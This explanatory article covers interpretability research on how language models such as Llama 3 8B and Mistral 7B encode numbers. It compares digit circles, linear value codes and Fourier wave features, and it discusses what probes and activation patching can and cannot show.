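# How language models represent numbers digit by digit in base 10

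## What would it mean for a model to store a number digit by digit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next piece of text. It works on lists of numbers computed from its input, and some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, investigate how those lists represent the quantities a text mentions. A model that reads 375 could store it as a single magnitude or as the separate digits 3, 7 and 5. Levy and Geva (2024) argued in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models store the digits. From the internal activity of two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they recovered all the digits of a number about nine times in ten, reading each digit from its position on its own circle. Other researchers found that similar models represent numbers along a line or as a set of waves.

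### From the text to the hidden state

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or numbers. Llama 3 8B's vocabulary has a token for every number from 0 to 999, so the model reads 375 as one token. Mistral 7B's only number tokens are single digits, so it reads 375 as the three tokens 3, 7 and 5.

The model looks up a vector for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to the vector at every token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a running sum:

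state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. Researchers also call it the residual stream, because each layer adds to it and later layers can use what earlier ones added. Attention brings in information from other positions, so the hidden state at the 5 in "3, 7, 5" can come to include information about the 3 and the 7. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the prompt "375 + 0 =", a competent model gives the highest probability to 375.

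An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's activation as one number, a weighted sum of the hidden state passed through a non-linear function. The layer then adds the neuron's fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to that activation. A neuron could, for example, be active for numbers ending in 5 and have a vector that raises the scores of answers ending in 5. Real neurons are seldom this specific. Many respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, as Barez and colleagues point out, so researchers look for representations of numbers in directions and planes of the hidden-state space as well as in single neurons.

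### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small function that researchers train to read a chosen quantity out of a hidden state. To probe for the tens digit, they run the model on many numbers, save the hidden state for each, fit a function from hidden state to tens digit, and test it on numbers left out of the fit. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the hidden state and so reads a position along a line. A circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point in a plane, and reads the point's angle. Outside arithmetic, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had already found the days of the week and the months of the year lying on circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

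A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this gap as a main limitation of the method. It also discusses control experiments with random labels, which suggest that a non-linear probe can be accurate because of memorisation. Llama 3 8B has only a thousand one-token numbers, so a flexible enough probe could learn a table that pairs each of them with its digits. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the probe on numbers outside its training set.

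Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing part of a hidden state during a run and observing the output. The most common intervention is patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of inserting activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the inserted activations carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Similarly, one could save the hidden state at 375 in "375 + 0 =", insert it into a run on "812 + 0 =", and check whether the model now answers 375.

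Success there would show that the hidden state carries the number, but not how the number is encoded. To test the encoding, Levy and Geva changed only the part of the hidden state that their probe associates with one digit, for instance to turn the 7 of 375 into a 2. If the model computes with separate digits, its answer should become 325. If it computes only with an overall magnitude, there is no reason to expect this edit to lower the number by exactly 50.

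### Three ways to store 375

The simplest candidate is a value code, in which the number is one quantity and the hidden state moves along a line as the number grows, so 375 lies just past 374 and far from 975. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argue for a code of this kind in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. Their probes predict the number's base-2 logarithm, which they chose for numerical stability. On that scale, 375 is at about 8.55. If a model itself used a logarithmic line, large numbers would be closer together, so the step from 375 to 376 would be about a hundredth as long as the step from 3 to 4.

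A digit code follows a number's written form, in which each digit's position determines its value, so 375 = 3 × 100 + 7 × 10 + 5 × 1. The digits depend on the base as well as the number. The same quantity is written as 567 in base 8, and an ordinary computer stores it in base 2 as 101110111. A digit code in base 10 would therefore mean that a model has learned a human convention that arithmetic does not require.

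To give each digit a place in the hidden-state space, Levy and Geva use a map from digits to points on a circle. For a digit t in base b,

circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b))

Each digit position has its own digit circle in its own plane. In base 10 the ten possible digits lie 36 degrees apart on the circle, from 0 at 0 degrees to 9 at 324 degrees, so 9 is next to 0. For 375, the hundreds digit is at 3 × 36 = 108 degrees, the tens digit at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and the units digit at 5 × 36 = 180 degrees. To read the number back, a circular probe takes the angle in each plane, divides it by 36 and rounds to the nearest digit. The base is written as b so that the same test can run in other bases. In base 8 the digits are 45 degrees apart, and the probe would have to find 5, 6 and 7, because 375 is written 567 in base 8.

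The remaining candidate also uses circles, but it takes the angle from the whole number. A wave of period T, also called a Fourier feature, is the pair cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T), which repeats each time the number n grows by T. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies additions of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models and describes the hidden state of a number as a line combined with waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Several waves together can identify a number even when no single wave can. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows this for 15 + 93 = 108 in GPT-2 XL, after further training on addition. Waves with long periods favour all numbers near 108, and waves with short periods pick out those with the right remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

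Digit circles and waves are easy to confuse, and it helps to put a few numbers side by side.

| What the hidden state would hold | 375 | 376 | 385 | 275 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: position on a line | 375 | 376 | 385 | 275 |
| Digit circle, hundreds | 108° | 108° | 108° | 72° |
| Digit circle, tens | 252° | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| Digit circle, units | 180° | 216° | 180° | 180° |
| Wave of period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
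| Wave of period 5 | 0° | 72° | 0° | 0° |
| Wave of period 10 | 180° | 216° | 180° | 180° |
| Wave of period 100 | 270° | 273.6° | 306° | 270° |

The units circle and the wave of period 10 are the same thing, so evidence for one is evidence for the other. The two accounts first differ at the tens digit. Going from 375 to 376 doesn't change the position on the tens circle, but it moves the wave of period 100 forward by 3.6 degrees, as every step does. In the last column, 375 and 275 have identical angles on all four waves, so a wave account also needs a line or a longer wave to distinguish them.

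A model could store a number in several of these ways at once, because each uses only a few of the hidden state's few thousand dimensions. A line takes up one dimension, three digit circles take up six, and a line with four waves takes up nine. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may hold several redundant codes.

### What noise does to each code

Computation inside a network is inexact, and small errors affect the codes differently. In a value code, which places numbers along a line, a small error changes a number to a nearby one. An error of up to 1 percent puts 375 between 371 and 379, so a model with this code should make near misses such as 374 or 377, and larger errors should be rarer.

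On a digit circle, the same disturbance usually has no effect, because one percent of a full turn is 3.6 degrees and the nearest digit changes only when the angle is off by more than 18. Levy and Geva suggest this as a reason why a model might come to prefer digits, since small errors disappear when the number is rounded back to whole digits. When a disturbance is large enough to change a digit, the size of the error depends on the column. A slip of one step turns 375 into 275 or 475, 365 or 385, 374 or 376. If all three digits slip equally often, only a third of these errors are in the ones column, where they are usually smallest. Because 0 and 9 are neighbours on the circle, 305 could also become 395 as easily as 315.

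Scattered errors of this kind were the first evidence for digits. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and according to Levy and Geva, wrong answers such as 633 or 823 are more likely than 831 or 834. In sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a pure value code, but not obviously with a wave code. If the short waves are right and the rough size is wrong, the answer keeps its last digit and is off by a multiple of 10, just as it would be after a mistake in the tens digit. The errors also don't show whether the model went wrong in reading the operands, adding them or producing the answer. They were a good reason to look inside the model, which is how Levy and Geva used them.

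### One token or three

How remarkable a digit code would be depends on how the model's tokenizer splits numbers. Tokenizers commonly split them either into single digits or into groups of up to three. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) lists Mistral and the first two generations of Llama among the models that read single digits, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among those that read groups.

When a model reads 375 as a single token, the input doesn't show that 375 shares its first digit with 312 or its last with 95. If the hidden state nevertheless contains a 3, a 7 and a 5, the model must have learned the digits from the way numbers occur in its training text. The scattered errors are also stronger evidence of digit-by-digit storage in such a model. A model that writes one digit at a time can produce 823 by getting one digit wrong, however it represents numbers internally. Llama 3 8B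 writes 823 as a single token, so the wrong 2 cannot be a mistake made between writing the 8 and the 3.

We would expect a model that reads 375 as the tokens 3, 7 and 5 to store the digits separately, because it receives them separately. But the tokens don't specify place value. The token 3 comes first in 37, 375 and 3750, and since the model processes text from left to right, its hidden state at the 3 cannot depend on how many digits follow. The input doesn't establish that the 3 means three hundreds until the last digit, and by then attention must have carried the 3 and the 7 forward. Levy and Geva therefore probe multi-token numbers at the last position.

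### Columns and carries

A digit code lends itself to the addition method that children learn at school. To add 375 and 248, we write one number under the other and add each column, starting from the right. In the units column, 5 + 8 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 4 = 11, and the carry makes it 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 3 + 2 = 5, and the carry makes it 6, so the answer is 623. The column sums are the totals before any carry is added, here 13, 11 and 5. A carry is the amount that passes from one column to the next higher one.

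Digit circles are well suited to adding the digits in each column modulo 10, but they lose the carry. A model can add two digits by adding their angles. The digits 5 and 8 are at 180 and 288 degrees, which add up to 468 degrees, or one full turn plus 108 degrees, the angle for 3. The full turn represents the carry, and it is lost because 468 and 108 degrees are the same point on the circle. A model that added only in this way would answer 513 instead of 623, with every column right modulo 10 but both carries missing. To get 623, it also needs information about whether the column to the right reached 10.

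## Can each digit be read out of the hidden state?

By early 2024 researchers could read a number's last digit and its approximate size from a model's hidden states, but not the exact number. Levy and Geva recovered exact numbers by training a separate probe for each digit.

### The last digit and the approximate size

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) came across evidence that models represent a number's last digit while studying how models count. They looked for the parts of a model that turn 2 into 3, Monday into Tuesday and January into February. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, they found single attention heads (the units that run in parallel in a layer's attention step) that handle many such sequences. To see what one of these heads in Pythia-1.4B responds to, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few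 directions from a learned set. The direction that contributed most to turning 13 into 14 was usually also the one that contributed most for 3, 23 and 93, which end in the same digit.

Gould and colleagues also trained a ten-way linear probe to predict the last digit of numerals, then applied it to tokens that are not numerals. The right answer is 2 for both "February", the second month, and "twelve". The probe was right for 94 of 102 such tokens, so the model uses similar directions for numerals and for other things that come in order. They did not look for the tens or hundreds digit.

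Zhu and colleagues probed for the size of the whole number. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral models 9,000 addition problems with operands of 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each operand. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half of them came within 1 percent of the number at any layer. A small neural network used as the probe did no better.

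A probe can have a strong correlation and a poor hit rate because the scale is so long. Numbers of 2 to 10 digits span about 30 units of base-2 logarithm, and an error of 1 percent is only 0.014 units. A probe that misses by 0.14 units is 10 percent off, but this hardly changes the correlation. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports an R² above 0.998 for a linear probe on Mistral 7B, so the probe accounts for more than 99.8 percent of the variation in the logarithms. If the logarithms were spread evenly over the range that Zhu and colleagues used, an R² of 0.998 would still allow a typical error of about 30 percent. The 2026 paper's R² fell to 0.51 on numbers from scientific papers.

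### One circular probe for each digit

Levy and Geva prompted Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with each number up to 2000 on its own, and saved the hidden state at the number's last token after every layer. For each base, they picked 1,800 numbers at random for training and kept 200 for testing. They fitted a separate circular probe for every digit position, base and layer.

A matrix P with two rows holds the weights of a probe's two sums, so P h is the point in the plane that the probe assigns to a hidden state h. If t is the digit that the probe should find and b is the base, the fit looks for the P that minimises

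sum over the training numbers of ‖P h − circle_b(t)‖²

This is the total squared distance between the points the probe produces and the points on the circle where the digits belong. To read a digit from a new hidden state, they convert the angle of P h into steps around the circle:

digit = (b / 2π) × atan2(P h)

The function atan2 computes an angle from both coordinates. An ordinary arctangent uses only their ratio, which is the same for opposite points on the circle, so in base 10 it would give the same angle for 2 and 7.

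Suppose that the probes for 375 gave the following outputs, which are invented for illustration:

| Digit position | Output of the probe | Angle | Angle ÷ 36° | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | (−0.45, 0.80) | 119.4° | 3.32 | 3 |
| Tens | (−0.25, −0.80) | 252.6° | 7.02 | 7 |
| Units | (−0.70, 0.10) | 171.9° | 4.77 | 5 |

None of these points lies exactly on the circle, and the hundreds probe is 11 degrees off, but all three digits come out right. The probes can do this without having met 375 in training, because they have met other numbers with a 3 in the hundreds place, a 7 in the tens place or a 5 in the units place. A classifier with one class for each number cannot. As *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) points out, a model has only one input vector for the token 42, so if we hold 42 out, the classifier has no example of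 its class. (That study's own solution was a probe built from waves.)

Only the probes' results on the 200 unseen numbers count as evidence here, because even these simple probes could memorise their training set. Both models' hidden states have 4,096 entries, so each row of P has more than twice as many weights as there are training numbers.

### The results in fifteen bases

The table gives the share of test numbers for which the probes got every digit right. The averages start at layer 3.

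| Base | Digits in 1999 | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
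| 9 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| **10** | **4** | **0.91** | **0.92** | **0.96** | **1.00** |
| 11 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 2000 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In base 10, the probes recovered the whole number in 91 percent of cases for Llama and 92 percent for Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Levy and Geva left those layers out because a model needs several layers to combine the digits of a multi-token number at its last token. This affects Llama as well as Mistral, since Llama reads numbers from 1000 upwards, about half of the set, as two tokens. At Mistral's best layer, the probes got all 200 test numbers right. The averages are more reliable, because choosing the best layer on the same 200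 numbers slightly inflates the result.

The other bases work as a control. Only the labels change, while the hidden states and fitting method stay the same, so a method that could extract digits from anything would also extract them in base 9. Bases 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12 give the fairest comparison because 1999 has four digits in each, as it does in base 10, and the averages in those bases never exceed 0.12. If errors on the four digits are independent, a score of 0.91 means that each probe is right about 98 percent of the time, while 0.08 means about 53 percent. Even 53 percent is well above guessing, probably because a number's leading digits follow from its approximate size in any base.

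This measure puts low bases at a disadvantage because more digits have to be right. A number near 2000 has eleven binary digits, so getting all of them right 16 percent of the time takes about 85 percent accuracy on each. The table is therefore stronger evidence that base 10 digits are easy to read than that binary digits are absent.

Levy and Geva note that base 5 is the exception but don't explain why. Part of the reason may be that 5 divides 10, so a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit. For instance, every number that ends in 3 or 8 in base 10 ends in 3 in base 5. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the last binary digit also depends only on the last decimal digit, and base 2 does much worse.

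In base 2000, every number is a single digit with its own point on one circle. Neighbouring points are 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe has to be accurate to within 0.09 degrees, whereas a base-10 probe can be off by up to 18 degrees. The base-2000 probe succeeded in fewer than 1 percent of cases, so the models don't hold the exact number on one circle in a form that this probe can read. They could still hold a rough value, and the linear probes of Zhu and colleagues suggest that they do.

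### Do the digits really lie in order?

Many probing studies use a ten-way classifier instead of a circular probe. The classifier computes ten weighted sums of the hidden state, one for each digit, and picks the largest. It works whenever the hidden states for the ten digits form groups it can separate, however those groups are arranged, even with 3 next to 8 and far from 4. A circular probe computes only two weighted sums, which must place the digits in circular order, with 3 between 2 and 4, and 9 next to 0. If it succeeds, the hidden-state space contains a plane in which the digits lie in that order.

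A linear probe for a digit arranges the values along a line, with 0 and 9 at opposite ends. Levy and Geva tried linear probes as well and found the same trends with lower accuracy. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) compared several probes on three-digit arithmetic in a Gemma model, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Circular probes, ten-way classifiers and small neural networks all recovered the model's answer with high accuracy in the deeper layers, but linear probes did poorly.

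However, the probes could place the digits in order around a circle even if the model does not. If the ten digits formed clusters in unrelated directions, a fit with thousands of dimensions to choose from could find a plane that shows them in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, and could just as well find one that shows them in the order 0, 7, 4, 1. Shuffling the digits' places on the circle and training the probes again would test for this. If the shuffled probes did equally well, the order would come from the fit and not from the model. Levy and Geva do not report such a test.

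Levy and Geva also show two plots that don't depend on a fit to a circle. Both use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the first, for layer 2 of Llama, the tokens from 0 to 999 form two half circles, a smaller one for 0 to 99 at the edge of a larger one for all the numbers, and the numbers increase clockwise along each. Levy and Geva take this as a sign that the model represents at least the hundreds and tens digits circularly. But a half circle doesn't place 9 next to 0, as a full circle would, and numbers arranged by size along a curved line would look much the same.

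The second plot, for layer 5, is more convincing. Each point is the average of the hidden states of all numbers with the same tens digit, so 101 and 406 fall in the same group. Averaging largely removes the effect of the hundreds and units digits. The ten averages again form a circular pattern. The method does not use the order of the digits, so their order around the circle must come from the model.

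Circular probes don't find a circle in every model. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained small models from scratch only on addition, then fitted circular probes to read the last digit from the models' number tokens. In a model trained on numbers of up to nine digits, split into groups of up to three digits, the probe was right for 84 percent of test tokens. In a model trained only on numbers below 1000, it was right for 11 percent, about chance.

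Levy and Geva's test on number words makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. They took the Llama probes, which they had trained only on numerals, and applied them to the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at layer 14, where the probes got 35 of the 51 words right (68.6 percent). A probe that had only memorised numeral tokens should not work on "twenty-two". The lower accuracy on words suggests that the match between words and numerals is only partial.

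### Are the digit planes at right angles?

In their introduction, Levy and Geva describe the digit circles as orthogonal. If the planes for the hundreds, tens and units were at right angles to one another, moving a hidden state within one plane would leave its position in the others unchanged. That would make it easier to change one digit and keep the rest, as they try to do in their intervention.

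Levy and Geva do not show that the planes of different digits are orthogonal, since they report no angles between them. Their appendix calls the two directions of a circular probe "approximately orthogonal", but these are the two rows of a single matrix P, which span the plane of one digit.

A probe can separate quantities even when the directions that store them overlap, so the accuracy of the probes doesn't settle whether the digits' directions overlap. For example, a state with two coordinates could store one quantity, p, along the direction (1, 0) and another, q, along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, and the state is (p + q, q). The second coordinate gives q, and subtracting it from the first gives p, so both can be read exactly, even though adding to q also changes the first coordinate.

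In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random are typically within about a degree of a right angle. We would therefore expect unrelated planes to be nearly orthogonal, and only a clear departure from 90 degrees would be surprising.

### Newer models and longer numbers

Later work has also read out the last digit accurately. Fu and colleagues trained ten-way classifiers on the input vectors of number tokens, before the first layer, in eight language models ranging from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the last digit scored 99.4 or more in all eight models, including two Mamba models, which are not transformers.

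Scores for the remainder after division by 7, which is the last digit in base 7, were close to chance or below it in seven of the models. But DeepSeek-V3's input vectors gave scores of 84.4 for this remainder and 92.0 for the remainder after division by 9. The sharp contrast between base 10 and other bases in Levy and Geva's table may therefore be weaker in very large models.

Fu and colleagues tested longer numbers, up to 999,999, using the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. In Llama 3 8B, a classifier scored 99.1 for the last digit, 98.5 for the last two digits together and 92.1 for the last three. In the other six models they tested, scores for the last three digits ranged from 88.4 to 99.0.

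These results are less of a replication than they seem. Llama 3 8B reads 123456 as the tokens 123 and 456, so the last token already contains the last three digits. Nine out of ten numbers below a million have six digits, so if the test numbers were a fair sample, the Llama classifiers seldom needed anything from an earlier token. Fu and colleagues say that the result extends to the last four digits, which requires information from an earlier token. But a classifier for the last three digits has a thousand classes, one for each combination, and we can't tell from its success whether the model stores the 4, the 5 and the 6 separately. We could find out by training one probe for each digit position, as Levy and Geva did.

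*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) used probes on a Llama model with about a billion parameters to recover the earlier tokens of a multi-token number from the hidden state at its last token. The study also found traces of preceding tokens that were not numbers. The earlier digits may therefore be present at the last position because the model tends to keep recent text available, not because it is assembling the number.

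An accurate digit probe is also less impressive when the model's input already contains the digits. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) ran classifiers on a network that takes in integers written in base 8, one digit at a time. The classifiers could perfectly read the remainder after division by 16 from the trained network, but also from the raw digits and from a copy of the network with random weights. This remainder depends only on the last two base-8 digits. Only quantities that combine several digit positions, such as the number of carries, distinguished the trained network from the untrained one.

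This is a problem for Levy and Geva's Mistral result, because Mistral also receives single digits and they report no test on an untrained model. Their Llama result is safer because Llama receives numbers such as 375 and 385 as one token each. An untrained model assigns those tokens unrelated random vectors, which leaves a probe nothing to generalise from. Training doesn't always add the structure a probe needs. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same ten billion tokens of text with Llama 3's tokenizer. A classifier for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's number tokens and about 0 on the LSTM's.

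None of these probes measures how much of the variation in the hidden states comes from the digits. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measured the distances between the hidden states of different numbers. The logarithm of the numbers' size explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in those distances, and digit count explained 8 to 15 percent. The paper concludes that digit structure is real but secondary to size. However, digit count is a coarse measure of digit structure, since 375 and 912 both have three digits but share none of them. A digit circle could also account for very little of the variation and still be easy to read, because a probe can ignore the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

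## Is the code made of digits, of waves or of a single value?

A probe can read the 3 of 39 even if the model doesn't store a 3, because the tens digit can also be worked out from the number's position on a wave of period 100, where 39 lies a little more than a third of the way round. Levy and Geva's probes would therefore have found nearly the same digits in a model that used waves. They would have failed on a model that had only a line, because a weighted sum of positions on a line gives another line, not a circle.

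### A helix of one line and four waves

Kantamneni and Tegmark give the most detailed wave account. They ran GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on the numbers from 0 to 359 and took the Fourier transform of the hidden states, which measures how strongly each period is present. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. Among the numbers from 0 to 99, the direction in which the hidden states varied most was also close to a straight line in the number. They combined these findings in a formula for the hidden state of a number a:

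h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

C is a matrix of fitted weights, with one column for each of the nine terms. A line with a single wave would trace a helix, like a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four waves a generalized helix. They included period 100 partly because its component was large and partly because our number system is base 10. The second reason is an assumption, so the fit is not independent evidence that the model uses a period of 100 rather than 90 or 120.

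Peaks in a Fourier transform are weak evidence by themselves. The peak at period 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark added one more number to the 360. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at a given period is necessary, but not sufficient, for a linear probe to read the remainder after division by that period.

Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested the helix by patching. They approximated the hidden state of a with the fitted formula, inserted the approximation into a run on a different number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. The polynomial is a smooth function of the number's size, so it represents a single-value code that may follow a curve. The last column uses only the nine directions in which the hidden states vary most.

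| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Waves without the line | Polynomial | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |

The helix has 86 percent of the effect of the real hidden state, and the polynomial has 37 percent. Removing the line from the helix reduces its effect only slightly. In division by 5, where the answer changes only once every five numbers, the polynomial does as well as the helix, so a rough value may be enough for some tasks but not others. In division and multiplication, the nine main directions do better than both, so the hidden state contains something useful that neither formula describes.

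The helix also passed a control that Levy and Geva do not report for their circles. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect on the answers, so the real helix's success depends on the order of the numbers and not just on the flexibility of the formula. But they did not test digit circles as an alternative. In their conclusion, they describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on, which is exact for the units digit but only approximate for the others.

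### The tens circle and the wave of period 100

The units circle is the same as the wave of period 10, so the digit and wave accounts can differ only from the tens digit upwards. The numbers 39 and 40 are 36 degrees apart on the tens circle but 3.6 degrees apart on the wave of period 100, while 30 and 39 coincide on the tens circle but are 32.4 degrees apart on the wave. This matters for arithmetic because adding angles on the wave includes the carry from the units column, but adding them on the tens circle leaves it out.

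How similar are the two codes overall? The following answer is a calculation from the definitions, not a published result. Write a number from 0 to 99 as n = 10t + u, where t is the tens digit and u the units digit. The tens circle places n at 36t degrees and the wave places it at 36t + 3.6u degrees, so the gap between them is 3.6u degrees and depends only on the units digit. To find how much of the tens circle consists of the wave, we average ten arrows of length 1 that point in the directions 0, 3.6, 7.2 and so on up to 32.4 degrees. The average arrow points at 16.2 degrees, and its length is

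sin(π/10) / (10 sin(π/100)) ≈ 0.984

The square of this length, 0.968, is the share of the tens circle's energy (its mean squared size) that comes from the wave of period 100. The other 3 percent or so comes from shorter waves, mainly with periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, which turn the long wave's steady motion into jumps of 36 degrees.

A probe that reads only the wave can still get every tens digit right, but it has to rotate the wave back by 16.2 degrees. Levy and Geva's fitting method would do this automatically, because the matrix P can include any rotation.

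| Number | Tens circle | Wave of period 100 | Wave turned back by 16.2° | Divided by 36° | Tens digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 108° | 108° | 91.8° | 2.55 | 3 |
| 35 | 108° | 126° | 109.8° | 3.05 | 3 |
| 39 | 108° | 140.4° | 124.2° | 3.45 | 3 |
| 40 | 144° | 144° | 127.8° | 3.55 | 4 |
| 49 | 144° | 176.4° | 160.2° | 4.45 | 4 |

The turned wave is never more than 16.2 degrees from the right point on the tens circle, and the probe misreads a digit only when the deviation exceeds 18 degrees. The hundreds digit works the same way with a wave of period 1000, where the largest deviation is 17.8 degrees. The probe still reads every digit correctly there, but with a margin of only 0.2 degrees.

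We therefore cannot tell digit circles from waves by high accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits, or by the circular pattern that Levy and Geva found when they averaged the hidden states for each tens digit. Averaging a wave of period 100 over all numbers with the same tens digit also gives ten points 36 degrees apart. Their intervention on the tens digit has the same target in both codes, too. For 375, half a turn on the tens circle changes the 7 into a 2, and half a turn on the wave changes 75 into 25, so both should give 325.

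### Longer waves in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for waves in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing the periods in advance. They gave the model additions such as "8+5=" and trained probes for every period from 1 to 150 to read the wave of the sum at the last token. The probes reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) similarly scanned periods from 2 to 100 in the same model and found that light fine-tuning sharpened the base-10 waves already there.

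The six periods fall into two groups. Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the units digit. Waves of period 20, 50 and 100 represent the tens digit in nearly the same way. With a suitable rotation, the wave of period 20 shows whether the tens digit is odd or even, and the wave of period 50 gives its remainder after division by 5. A model that represents two decimal digits, each in several ways, would be expected to have periods much like these.

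However, the match is looser for the shorter of these waves. Suppose that each digit contributes separately to the hidden state, in any arrangement, and that the numbers are evenly spread. By the same kind of calculation as before, a linear probe could then recover the waves with an R² of at most about 0.97 for period 100, 0.88 for period 50 and 0.41 for period 20. A clearly higher R² at period 20 would show that the model has something smoother than separate digits. The finding that period 20 is reliably recoverable suggests this, but how strongly depends on the R².

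Another result from Feucht and colleagues fits both accounts. When Llama answers "What is six months after August?", it first computes 8 + 6 = 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers inserted the hidden state that carries this 14 into an addition prompt, the probability of 14 rose, but so did the probability of 114. A wave code predicts both increases because all six waves have the same angles at 14 and 114. A digit code also predicts them if the hundreds digit is missing. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds place when it reasons about months.

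### Where the two codes would fail differently

A digit code and a wave code should produce different errors for numbers on either side of a multiple of ten. Suppose the model has only the wave, and noise shifts its angle by up to 3.6 degrees in either direction, with every shift in that range equally likely. For a number ending in 0 or 9, the angle before noise is 1.8 degrees from the point where the tens digit changes, so the tens probe misreads the number a quarter of the time. It makes no mistakes on numbers ending in 1 to 8. The probe would be right for 95 percent of all numbers, and every error would cross a boundary between tens, such as reading 39 as forty-something or 40 as thirty-something.

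If the model has a tens circle, the same noise causes no errors. More noise would cause errors equally often for 35 and 39. Levy and Geva report their probes' accuracy but not which numbers the probes got wrong. Sorting those numbers by last digit would be an easy way to compare the codes.

A probe in base 100, which Levy and Geva did not test, would also help tell digits from waves. The last two decimal digits form a single base-100 digit, and its circle is the wave of period 100. If the model has only tens and units circles, the best linear probe puts all ten numbers from 30 to 39 at the same point, so it can be right for only about one number in ten. If the model has the wave, the probe should do much better. Levy and Geva's results imply that each base-10 digit probe is right about 98 percent of the time. A wave would give that accuracy on the tens digit if its angle were off by up to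 2.25 degrees, and the base-100 probe would then be right about 80 percent of the time.

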